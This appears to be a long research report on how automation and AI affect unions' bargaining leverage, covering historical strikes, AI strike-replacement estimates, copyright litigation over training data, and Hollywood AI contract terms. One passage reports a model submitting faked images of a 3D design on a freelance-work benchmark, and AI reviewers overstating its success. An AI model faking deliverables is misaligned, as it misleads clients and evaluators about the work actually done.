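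| Later leverage | Lasted | Lasted | Gone by 1974 | Mostly gone by 1947 | Eroded over decades | Strong over records, weak in television |

The kind of settlement a union wins predicts surprisingly little about whether it keeps its leverage. Atlantic longshoremen and coal miners both got levies, but the longshoremen's leverage lasted while the miners' slowly declined. Longshoremen and printers both got guarantees, but only the longshoremen could still shut down their industry afterwards. The terms of a settlement seem to matter mostly for workers who already have jobs.

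Growth in demand affects a union's membership more than its leverage. Telephone traffic grew for decades while operators lost the power to interrupt it. New York's share of cargo shrank, yet its dockworkers' union closed every major port on two coasts in 2024.

Control of hiring helped the Pacific longshoremen, but it did not protect the printers, who had more of it than anyone. Their control over which printers were hired stopped mattering once the News could publish without printers.

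The remaining condition is whether customers could still get the product when union members stopped work. They could not get cargo off ships on either coast, but they could get newspapers, local telephone calls, and eventually coal and television music. This condition separates the two dock unions from the rest better than any other in the table. The coal and music cases also show that a union has to watch for supplies from producers other than its own employers, as well as from the machine.

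### Cases that don't fit

The printers won their guarantee after their strike threat had failed, when the explanation predicts they would get nothing. The publishers had other reasons to offer it, so high output during a strike may take time to affect the terms a union gets.

Musicians fit the pattern poorly for a different reason. They won a levy that has lasted almost eighty years, although a record can be replayed without them. Their case suggests that leverage comes from the work the employer will need next. Their win also depended on a federal court refusing to stop Petrillo's recording ban when the Justice Department sued in 1942.

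Coal miners had jurisdiction over the new machines, and their employers could produce little during a strike, but the miners still went into decline. A looser version of the explanation, which also counts output from non-union mines, accounts for this. But because the explanation was revised after the result was known, coal supports the revised version only weakly.

The telephone workers' union grew while the operators' occupation nearly disappeared. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the case being scored is the union or the occupation, and no scoring rule determines which to use.

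### Six conditions and six cases

With six conditions and only six cases, a good match can easily be luck. Suppose the two dock unions count as having kept lasting leverage and the other four don't. There are 15 ways to choose two cases out of six. A condition that has nothing to do with leverage, but happens to be present in two cases, therefore has a 1 in 15 chance of picking out the two dock unions. If all six conditions were irrelevant and independent in this way, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

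1 − (14/15)^6 ≈ 0.34

That is about one in three. The real conditions are not independent, which makes their effects harder to separate. The Pacific docks had low strike output, control of hiring, little non-union competition and fast-growing trade at the same time, so any of the four could explain the outcome there.

The cases aren't independent either. They share a country and much of the same labor law. Two of them involve neighboring dockworkers' unions that both faced containerization, so their successes may count as only one.

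Another problem with strike output as an explanation is that an employer that loses little in a strike faces a weaker union almost by definition. Strike output is useful for forecasting only if someone can estimate it before bargaining starts. The telephone companies could have estimated it from the share of lines with dial service, and the News found out by publishing for a few weeks without its printers.

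Newspapers would allow a much better test. Hundreds of American dailies bought the same typesetting equipment within about twenty years, but their contracts and degree of union control varied. Dertouzos and Quinn used these differences to study who got compensated. A researcher could follow the same papers through their next two or three contracts to see whether unions that could still delay an edition won better terms than those that couldn't.

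## How far AI can replace creative and office workers during a dispute and after it

In late 2026, how much work a newspaper or an insurance office can produce during a strike depends on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can do without the usual staff, and on how many people remain to check the results. Neither employer can estimate this output from a count as simple as the number of telephone dial lines.

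### What agents can finish on their own

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar and draft summaries of online research. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

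AI models score lower on tests that come closer to a whole job. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its own work and gave to six models, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The group graded the models by the standards it applies to staff. The leading models averaged 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models the group tested in November met its standard for an employee, including the two that top its general index of AI ability. But 11 tasks from one research group are a poor guide to clerical work, much of which is more routine.

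The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay on the website Upwork, including animations, architectural designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Stronger models have come out since.

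The projects were worth about $600 on average, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on an attempt. A client who tries the AI first, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, saves money only if the success rate times $600 exceeds the cost of the attempt. The AI therefore has to succeed more than 25 percent of the time if an attempt costs $150, but only more than about 8 percent of the time if it costs $50. A drop in price can make AI worth using even if its success rate stays the same. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

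### Managers who stay at work

These tests measure what AI can do alone, but an employer facing a strike still has its managers. Suppose they could cover a share g of the strikers' work by hand. With AI, they need a fraction c of the usual time to check each piece of work, and a fraction f of the pieces are so poor that they have to start again. The average piece then takes c + f of the usual time, and strike output is

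m = g/(c + f)

This holds as long as c + f is less than 1, since otherwise the managers would do better without AI, and as long as m doesn't exceed 1.

Suppose managers can do 15 percent of the strikers' work by hand, and checking an AI draft takes a quarter of the time needed to do the same work by hand. They can then keep 60 percent of the work going if every draft is usable, 43 percent if a tenth of the drafts fail, and 20 percent if half do. If AI failed as often as Fable 5 did on whole freelance projects, the managers would get more done without it. AI can therefore help an employer through a strike long before it can do the strikers' jobs, but mainly by doing small, predictable parts of those jobs.

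People still have to do much of the checking. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, tried replacing its human reviewers with AI. The AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D design, and a reviewer had to open the design file to discover that they were fake.

Some work is hard to hand over to AI, however reliable the AI is. A newspaper without reporters can use AI to rewrite agency stories, but it has few ways to get a reluctant source to talk. An office can often use AI to process standard claims and let the unusual ones wait. The backlog does little harm in the first week and more in the second month, so AI probably weakens a short strike more than a long one.

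### AI in three newspaper strikes

In December 2024 nearly 500 journalists at the Guardian in London struck against the sale of its sister paper, the Observer. Management allegedly used AI during the strike to suggest headlines and describe photos for people using screen readers, though management disputes the details (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*). OnLabor reports that the strikers noticed because the headlines looked "weird". A union member quoted in London Freelance Branch's *Reform needed at the Guardian* identified the tool as Headline Helper and said using it broke an agreement to consult staff and readers before any rollout.

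The company put out a skeleton paper and website, and it signed the sale of the Observer on the second of the four strike days. AI probably didn't decide the outcome, because headlines are a small part of producing a newspaper and a few thin editions of the Guardian did little harm to the Observer's buyer. The journalists did win severance terms for Observer staff who didn't want to move to the new owner.

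A strike began at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette in October 2022. In early 2024, the journalists' union filed a grievance over the use of AI in a print edition, People's World reported. The owner had also hired more than two dozen people to replace strikers, according to Common Dreams, so AI did at most part of the strikers' work.

In the third case, the head of the AI company Perplexity offered its services to the New York Times while the publisher's software staff were on strike in 2024. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacing journalists or engineers. As OnLabor points out, the strikers normally provided that support.

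None of these strikes clearly failed because of AI. But all three cases date from 2024, and current models can do far more, so the cases are better evidence that employers will try AI during a strike than of how well it would work now.

According to OnLabor, it is unclear how US courts would apply the rule on permanent replacements when the replacement is software. The International Labour Organization's Committee on Freedom of Association has long held that hiring workers to break a strike outside essential services seriously violates that freedom, but it has not yet considered AI. Its opinions carry little weight in American courts.

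OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* proposes that the NLRB presume an employer is breaking the law if it permanently automates economic strikers' jobs during the strike. The employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the technology had improved enough during the strike to cost less than permanent replacement workers. This exception could apply so often that the presumption would have little effect, because AI prices and abilities now change noticeably within a few months. A contract term offers more reliable protection, and some performers' contracts restrict the use of digital replicas during a strike.

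### Models that change faster than contracts

AT&T took 59 years to replace its manual exchanges, and the New York printers' contract lasted eleven years, but the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months. If the share of its normal output that an office can maintain during a strike rises from 20 to 60 percent over a three-year contract, the share that a strike can stop falls from 80 to 40 percent before the union is next free to strike.

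Attrition can't keep up with that. Printers with guaranteed jobs typically left at 8 percent a year, and at that rate a staff takes more than eight years to shrink by half. An employer that expects its models to improve every few months has less reason to promise jobs until retirement, unless it also expects its business to grow.

But offices change more slowly than AI models do. An employer that adopts agents has to change other parts of its operation too, as AT&T did when it adopted dial telephones. It has to give the agents access to its records, decide who is responsible for their mistakes and rewrite its procedures. A strike is a bad time to start, because the people who know the procedures have walked out. The tools most useful to an employer during a strike are therefore probably the ones it already uses, such as a headline tool. A union that waits for a dispute before bargaining over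 these tools may be too late.

### Work outside the union's reach

Non-union mines weakened the miners' union once they supplied a quarter of the country's soft coal. Most creative and office unions start with a much smaller share of their field, as Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) shows:

| Occupation or industry | Employees, millions | Union members |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 15.8 | 8.7% |
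| Sales | 12.2 | 2.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 | 3.7% |
| Finance | 4.7 | 0.8% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.4 | 6.6% |
| Film and sound recording | 0.4 | 11.0% |
| Publishing | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| All employees | 146.7 | 10.0% |

These rates come from a household survey and are imprecise for small industries. They can also understate a particular union's strength. Union density in film is only 11 percent, but the large studios hire most of their writers and actors from unions that cover nearly everyone they want.

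The survey leaves out the self-employed, who do much of the work in writing, design and illustration. US labor law doesn't give independent contractors the right to bargain collectively, and they may violate antitrust law if they agree on prices. An employer can therefore take work out of a union's reach by sending it to freelancers. Text and images also cost almost nothing to move, whereas a shipping line that avoids union ports has to send its cargo hundreds of miles out of the way.

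Union members in office jobs had median earnings of $1,145 a week in 2025, compared with $963 for non-union workers. Differences in employers and jobs explain part of that 19 percent gap, but it suggests why an employer might move work to a non-union firm. AI adds to that incentive by letting a small non-union firm take on projects that used to need a large staff.

Outside competition threatens media unions more than clerical ones. Readers can switch to another website in seconds when their newspaper is on strike, but students can't easily change universities when the registrar's staff walk out. A university therefore faces less immediate pressure from competitors, and its clerical union has more to fear from AI and outside contractors than from rival universities.

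### Whether cheaper work means more work

For AI to add jobs as the Linotype did, demand has to grow faster than labor per unit falls.

Suppose AI cuts the human time in a piece of design work by 40 percent. Output then has to rise by two-thirds to keep the same number of people employed. If labor was 80 percent of the cost and customers get the whole saving, the price falls by 32 percent. For sales to rise by two-thirds, each successive 1 percent drop in price would have to increase them by about 1.3 percent.

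Software and custom advertising might pass that test. News and entertainment will have more difficulty, because audiences have limited time and much online material is already free.

Early evidence from freelancers is discouraging. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Upwork freelancers in writing and other affected occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. These losses were small, but ChatGPT was then far weaker than today's models.

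### Where displaced workers could go

Secretarial work absorbed some of the young women who would once have become telephone operators. It is a weaker alternative for displaced workers now, because the AI agents that update customer records can also manage calendars and draft letters. Designers, clerks and programmers who lose their jobs and look for similar work will often find it exposed to the same software.

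Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that building trades unions are already benefiting from the data center boom. Construction and extraction jobs are 16.4 percent unionized, nearly twice the rate in office support. But only 6.9 million employees hold these jobs. If a tenth of office support workers moved into them, the number of jobs would have to grow by 23 percent, and most of the newcomers would have to learn a physical trade.

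A union may fare better than its members whose jobs are automated, as the Communications Workers did by representing technicians as well as operators. The people who set up and supervise AI are the closest equivalent of those technicians today, but many of them work in computer occupations, where fewer than one employee in 25 belongs to a union.

### Evidence of displacement so far

Employment in the occupations exposed to AI had not fallen by 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4 percent more employees in office support than in 2024, and 5 percent more in computer and mathematical occupations. Employment in arts and media grew by about 1.4 percent, roughly in line with employment as a whole. The bureau warns that the two years aren't strictly comparable, partly because a government shutdown canceled one month's survey, but a large wave of displacement should still have shown up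 in these figures.

Job losses may be hidden among people who have just started work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

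The study compares workers within the same company, so problems affecting the whole company can't easily explain the result. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have hit junior software jobs especially hard. The decline also began when few companies were making much use of the new models, and ADP's clients aren't a random sample of employers.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no change in pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2 percent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, and mostly describe people who already had jobs. Both studies could therefore be right if employers protect current staff and hire fewer beginners, as German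 manufacturers did when they bought robots.

Layoff counts miss that kind of change. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI, less than 5 percent of all the cuts they announced. That figure may overstate AI's role, because employers choose the reason they give, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting weak sales. But it also leaves out vacancies that employers decide not to fill, and it covers a year in which models were much weaker than they are now.

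In October 2026, the union for Yale's clerical workers, which represents nearly 4,000 people, published a report blaming AI for "passive automation", its term for a decline in staff without mass layoffs (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). The union has an interest in this explanation, and budget cuts can also leave jobs unfilled. In journalism, job cuts related to AI still seem to be marginal, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*.

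### Whether labor's leverage disappears

Some writers expect AI to end labor's leverage in every occupation. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares advanced AI to oil. A government funded by oil can neglect its people because it doesn't depend on their work or taxes. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does most work, companies and governments will have the same reason to stop investing in ordinary people. They expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first, then automate increasingly senior ones.

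*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to politics and culture, describing how people could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on human labor. As AI takes over that labor, companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors. Governments that draw their revenue from AI have less need to please voters, so people may not be able to win back through politics what they have lost at work.

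AI that could do most jobs would be worse for workers than earlier automation. Output during a strike would approach 100 percent of normal, and strikers could earn less elsewhere because AI would be doing those jobs too. When operators and longshoremen were displaced, the economy still needed people for nearly all other work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the strongest case that people will stay necessary for longer. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading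 agents. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

Slow change would protect workers' jobs more than their leverage, as the Daily News printers found in 1974. A rule that a qualified person must approve each document keeps someone employed, but during a strike that person could be a manager. A strike also gives an employer a strong reason to make changes it would otherwise have put off. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize some obstacles to change, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

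The two sides expect different things in at least four places:

- **A long office strike.** If an employer that already uses agents loses its clerical staff for two months, Drago and Laine's argument implies that service will eventually stay close to normal. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that unusual cases will pile up until the employer needs its staff back.
- **Hiring of beginners.** If AI is working its way up from the bottom, jobs for young workers should keep shrinking even when the economy is strong, and the losses should spread to experienced staff.
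- **Employers whose AI passes the test.** Once models meet an organization's standard for its own employees, either it soon employs fewer people, or other bottlenecks keep its staff in place for years.
- **Human approval.** Laws, insurers and customers often insist that a person take responsibility for a decision. If they still do when AI makes fewer mistakes than people, human workers will keep some leverage that doesn't depend on ability.

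Evidence on how far AI can replace creative and office workers during a dispute would help unions most, and it is the scarcest. The only documented cases are brief or partial uses of AI at newspapers in 2024. A union could also lose its leverage long before it is clear whether AI can replace human labor in general, because AI can break a strike just by letting one employer's managers keep enough of the work going.

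## Who controls the work that AI models are trained on

Developers train AI models on enormous collections of existing text, so a writer's old articles and books can help build software that competes with the writer. Longshoremen's work on the docks, by contrast, did not help build container cranes. Musicians who made records were in a similar position to writers, but a record only repeats one performance, whereas a model can learn from millions of works and produce new ones.

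If AI depends on union members' work, the members may be able to charge for it or refuse to supply it, depending on what developers still need and who owns the work.

### What a refusal can withhold

A strike withholds future work, but it can't take back a novel that a developer copied in 2022 and can use again for its next model. If every writer whose work is in a training collection refused to cooperate tomorrow, the developer would lose almost nothing, so m in the strike model would be close to 1. A court could still order the developer to stop using its copies.

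Developers still want new material. They need current news because a model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. They also want new performances and expert feedback. Experts write sample answers or choose the better of two answers from the model, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

Experts could refuse to give feedback on models, but developers usually hire them as contractors, often through intermediaries, and few belong to a union that covers this work. If one group of lawyers refuses, a developer can recruit another. News is harder to replace because old articles don't cover yesterday's council vote, though a rival paper might have covered it.

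### Who can say no

Under US copyright law, the employer counts as the author of whatever an employee writes as part of the job. Lawyers call such writing a work made for hire. The rule also covers nine kinds of commissioned work, including contributions to films and magazines, if both sides sign an agreement that the work is made for hire.

| Whose work | Usual copyright owner | Who can license it for training |
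|---|---|---|
| Staff journalist | Employer | Employer |
| Screenwriter on a studio film | Studio | Studio |
| Academic author | Often the publisher, after a transfer | Publisher |
| Author of a general-interest book | Author | Depends on the publishing contract |
| Freelance journalist | Freelancer, unless the contract transfers it | Whoever holds the rights |
| Insurance clerk | Employer | Employer |

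A studio or newspaper can therefore sell a training license without asking its writers, unless a contract limits it. The Hollywood guilds have won some rights to be notified of such licenses, but these rights don't let them block a sale.

Independent authors can refuse to license their work, but one refusal hardly matters to a developer with many other books. Suppose 1,000 novels together add $1 million to a model's earnings, and leaving out any one of them reduces those earnings by $200. A developer that expects the other authors to sign won't pay any author more than $200, so all 1,000 together would get at most $200,000. If they could refuse together, they would be bargaining over the full $1 million.

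### Why freelancers can't simply set a price

Authors who agreed on a minimum license fee would risk breaking antitrust law, which treats independent authors as competing businesses. Congress exempted unions, but the exemption protects bargaining over labor, not over goods already made. In *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942), the Supreme Court refused to apply the rules for labor disputes to independent fishermen bargaining over the price of their fish.

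In 2022, however, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England and Puerto Rico ruled that jockeys could strike for higher pay even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labor. A freelancer whom a developer pays by the hour to grade answers seems closer to the jockeys, while an author licensing a finished book seems closer to the fishermen. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

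Independent authors may also lobby, sue, and license their work together. American songwriters have licensed their songs collectively since 1914 through a society called ASCAP. Each songwriter gives the society permission to license their songs but stays free to make separate deals. A radio station pays one fee for the whole catalog, and the society divides the money according to how often each song is played. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that such a blanket license is not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no songwriter could offer the same product alone.

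But under a settlement with the government, ASCAP has to license its music to any station that asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. This brings in money somewhat as a levy does, but it doesn't let songwriters threaten to withhold their music. A similar society for AI training could pay authors without giving them anything like the power to strike.

### What courts have decided about training

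Developers argue that they don't need licenses because training is fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to approve a use they consider transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Silicon Canals describes this distinction as favorable to the industry. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

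In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled the other way in a different kind of case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The startup ROSS had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos written for it by contractors, who based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. ROSS then advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work*, 2026) and held that it was not fair use.

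ROSS's system returned passages from existing court opinions without writing new text. The judges stressed this difference from generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test how far the reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The ruling protects Thomson Reuters against a competitor, but the editors who wrote the headnotes gain little from it. Their employer, Thomson Reuters, owns the headnotes and has used them to train its own AI search tool, and the ruling gives the editors no protection against their employer's AI.

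The biggest pending case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Justice Department has sided with the developers on that question. Of the 52 briefs outsiders had submitted by the end of October, 26 supported the authors and publishers, 18 supported the developers and eight were neutral (Albanese 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*).

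Much of the argument is about whether unlicensed training deprives copyright owners of license fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, says a robust market for training licenses already exists. The law professor Matthew Sag denies this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that developers in existing deals may be paying for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. A collecting society might solve part of that problem, but the payments would be small. A developer that paid $1 billion a year for a billion web pages would pay $1 a page per year.

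Sag also argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for collective harms such as a flood of competing AI books. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes copyright will protect an occupation, because a novelist can lose sales to AI books even if none of them copies a sentence of the novelist's work. Stein has also thrown out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI said the study's author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies having one, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose OpenAI's request to exclude the study.

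The unions of screenwriters, actors and musicians jointly filed a brief against the developers, arguing that unlicensed training hurts "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as companies (Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). The unions are probably right about who gets hurt. But if OpenAI loses, the right to charge for training will belong to the copyright owner, which for most of these unions' members is a studio or a record company.

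### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup had already ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was legal, so its settlement with book authors resolved the remaining claim, which was about how it got them. Fortune (2026) instead describes the settlement as payment for training Claude models on pirated books. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, none of its commercial models was trained on the two pirate collections in the settlement. The payment per book is therefore mainly compensation for piracy and a poor guide to what a training license is worth.

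The settlement covers 482,460 listed books, and owners had claimed 91 percent of them by April 2026. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would go out in late November. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts the first payment at $2,203.56 per book, which implies a total of about $3,150. Publishers get half by default, so a typical novelist will receive about $1,570 per book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls publishers the big winners, since a large publisher collects its half on thousands of books. The lawyers get about $101.5 million.

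Owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's copying before late August 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce or anything it does later. The settlement pays nothing for unlisted books, newspaper articles or screenplays, and owners of those works keep their claims. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that some people outside the settlement have already sued separately.

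### Who gets the money from licenses

Book authors have done best where the publisher needed their consent. In 2024 HarperCollins agreed to license some older nonfiction books to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 each over three years. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that authors could choose whether to take part and would get half, or about $833 a year per book. The academic publishers Wiley and Taylor & Francis signed licenses worth millions of dollars, according to a separate Publishers Weekly (2024) article. Academic authors who have transferred their copyrights can't block such a deal, and any payment depends on their contract with the publisher.

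OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for posts that users wrote for free, according to The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*.

Many American publishers have signed licenses without giving newsroom staff a share, and most newsroom unions have never seen the terms. *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* contrasts this with France, where some journalists get several hundred euros a year and Le Monde has promised its journalists 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue, with no ceiling. French journalists have stronger unions and a legal advantage. A 2019 European Union directive gave news publishers a separate right over online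 use of their articles and required that journalists get an appropriate share of the revenue.

### A license fee and a lost salary

Suppose a news company gets $50 million a year for a license, the yearly average of the reported News Corp deal, and employs 5,000 journalists at $80,000 each. The staffing and pay figures are invented. The table compares a deal that gives the journalists 25 percent of the license money, as at Le Monde, with an unlikely one that gives them all of it.

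| | 25% share | Whole fee |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists' money per year | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| Payment per journalist | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Payment as a share of salary | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Full salaries it could replace | 156 | 625 |

If the company uses AI to cut 500 jobs, it saves $40 million a year in salaries, more than three times what it pays out under the 25 percent share. A journalist who loses one of those jobs and finds another at $60,000 earns $100,000 less over five years. That journalist would receive $12,500 from the license, and only if payments continued after the layoff.

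Each person's share depends on how many people divide the money. With half as many journalists, each would get $5,000 a year, still only 6 percent of salary. But the archive also contains articles by former staff and freelancers. If 20,000 of them shared equally with the original 5,000, each person would get $500.

### Whether training payments restore leverage

Licensing its archive can make an employer richer without making the union stronger. In the ten-worker example before the machine arrived, the employer took in 100 a day, a strike stopped all of that income, and the crew earned 60. Suppose the employer also gets 20 a day for licensing its archive, even during a strike. The crew still earns 60, because a strike still stops only 100 a day, and the employer keeps the whole fee. The employer can also hold out longer.

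If the license instead requires a steady supply of new work, and the fee stops when the crew walks out, the crew gets 70 under the same formula. The crew gets half the license money without owning any copyright. A newsroom union therefore has more to gain from a license for current reporting than from one for the archive, if the developer can withhold payment when new articles stop.

A share of license revenue is still worth having. But the employer can try to reduce it in the next contract, and the developer may not renew the license if courts decide that training is fair use. Ending a license also doesn't undo the training, so a writer who refuses to renew may still face competition from a model trained on the earlier work.

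News publishers are also divided, while the buyers are a handful of rich companies, according to an industry source quoted in Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*. OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A strike by journalists at a smaller publisher with no deal wouldn't interrupt any license, and the developer could keep buying news from the larger one.

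## Writers and actors: AI terms in film, television, games and advertising

Studios usually own the scripts they commission and the films they make, so Hollywood's writers and actors can't rely on copyright to control how AI uses their work. They have to win that control in their contracts. They got their first AI terms through long strikes in 2023 and added to those terms in 2026 without striking.

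The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the major studios and streaming services together.

### What the 2023 strikes won

Writers struck from May to September 2023. WGA (2023) summarized the AI terms they won:

- AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", which is roughly the contract's name for scripts and other writing that studios pay for.
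- A company must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI.
- A company can't require writers to use AI software, though they may use it if the company agrees.
- The guild kept the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

Under the rule on literary material, a studio that has a chatbot produce a screenplay and then hires a writer to fix it cannot pay only for a rewrite or give the writer less credit. The contract treats that person as the screenplay's first writer, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

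These terms protect what a writer earns from a script, but not the number of writers. The 2023 contract protects that number through a separate crew-size rule, much like the longshoremen's minimum gang, although the guild didn't present it as an AI rule. A season of 7 to 12 television episodes needs at least five writers, and a longer one needs six. The studio must employ them for 20 weeks or until the writers' room closes, whichever is shorter. The rule doesn't apply if one person writes the whole season, and AI may make that exception easier to use by helping a single writer draft ten episodes on schedule.

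The actors struck in July, and SAG-AFTRA called them back to work on November 9. Their main AI gains concerned digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of identifiable performers. A studio that made a replica of an actor it had hired generally needed the actor's consent to use it in new scenes, and had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. The studios promised only to notify the union about synthetic performers, which resemble no identifiable person, and to bargain over them.

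### Why the studios settled in 2023

AI could not yet replace a cast or write a script that a studio would want to film. With both unions on strike, most scripted production under their contracts stopped. Like the record companies that had stockpiled recordings in 1942, the studios still had old films and finished programs to sell, but that stock was running down. Actors had also stopped promoting finished films.

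The pay settlement suggests that the strikes hurt the studios. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that actors got raises of 7, 4 and 3.5 percent, instead of the usual 3 percent a year.

The AI terms are weaker evidence of leverage, because an employer gives up little by accepting limits on a machine it can't use yet. But the studios did resist. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that they have long been reluctant to write rules for technology with no record of use, and that their reluctance contributed to the deadlock over AI that led to a strike.

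### Notice of training licenses

In their 2026 contract with the studios, the writers kept all their AI terms from 2023 and gained one more. A company that licenses scripts for AI training must now notify the Writers Guild in writing (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", but the company doesn't have to pay writers anything.

The rule also covers a license only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the studio receives compensation, and the AI system is a commercial product open to the public that learns from the scripts to create new material. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts owes no notice under this clause, but it must meet the guild twice a year on request to discuss its use of generative AI.

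Notice has some value because a union can't ask for a share of a license it doesn't know about. The two sides also preserved their rights under federal labor law, which lets the guild seek further information. But if the contract bars strikes during its term, as most do, the guild has little it can threaten at such a meeting before May 2030.

Actors and directors got similar notice rules. None of the three unions got a share of licensing revenue close to the 25 percent that Le Monde promised its journalists.

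### New rules for copying an actor

The actors changed more of their AI terms than the writers did. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the new clauses and many of the rules they replaced:

| Use of a replica | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Made from film footage, without a scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as a replica made from a scan |
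| Made by someone other than the producer, such as the performer | Consent and benefit contributions, but pay open to negotiation | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals |
| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
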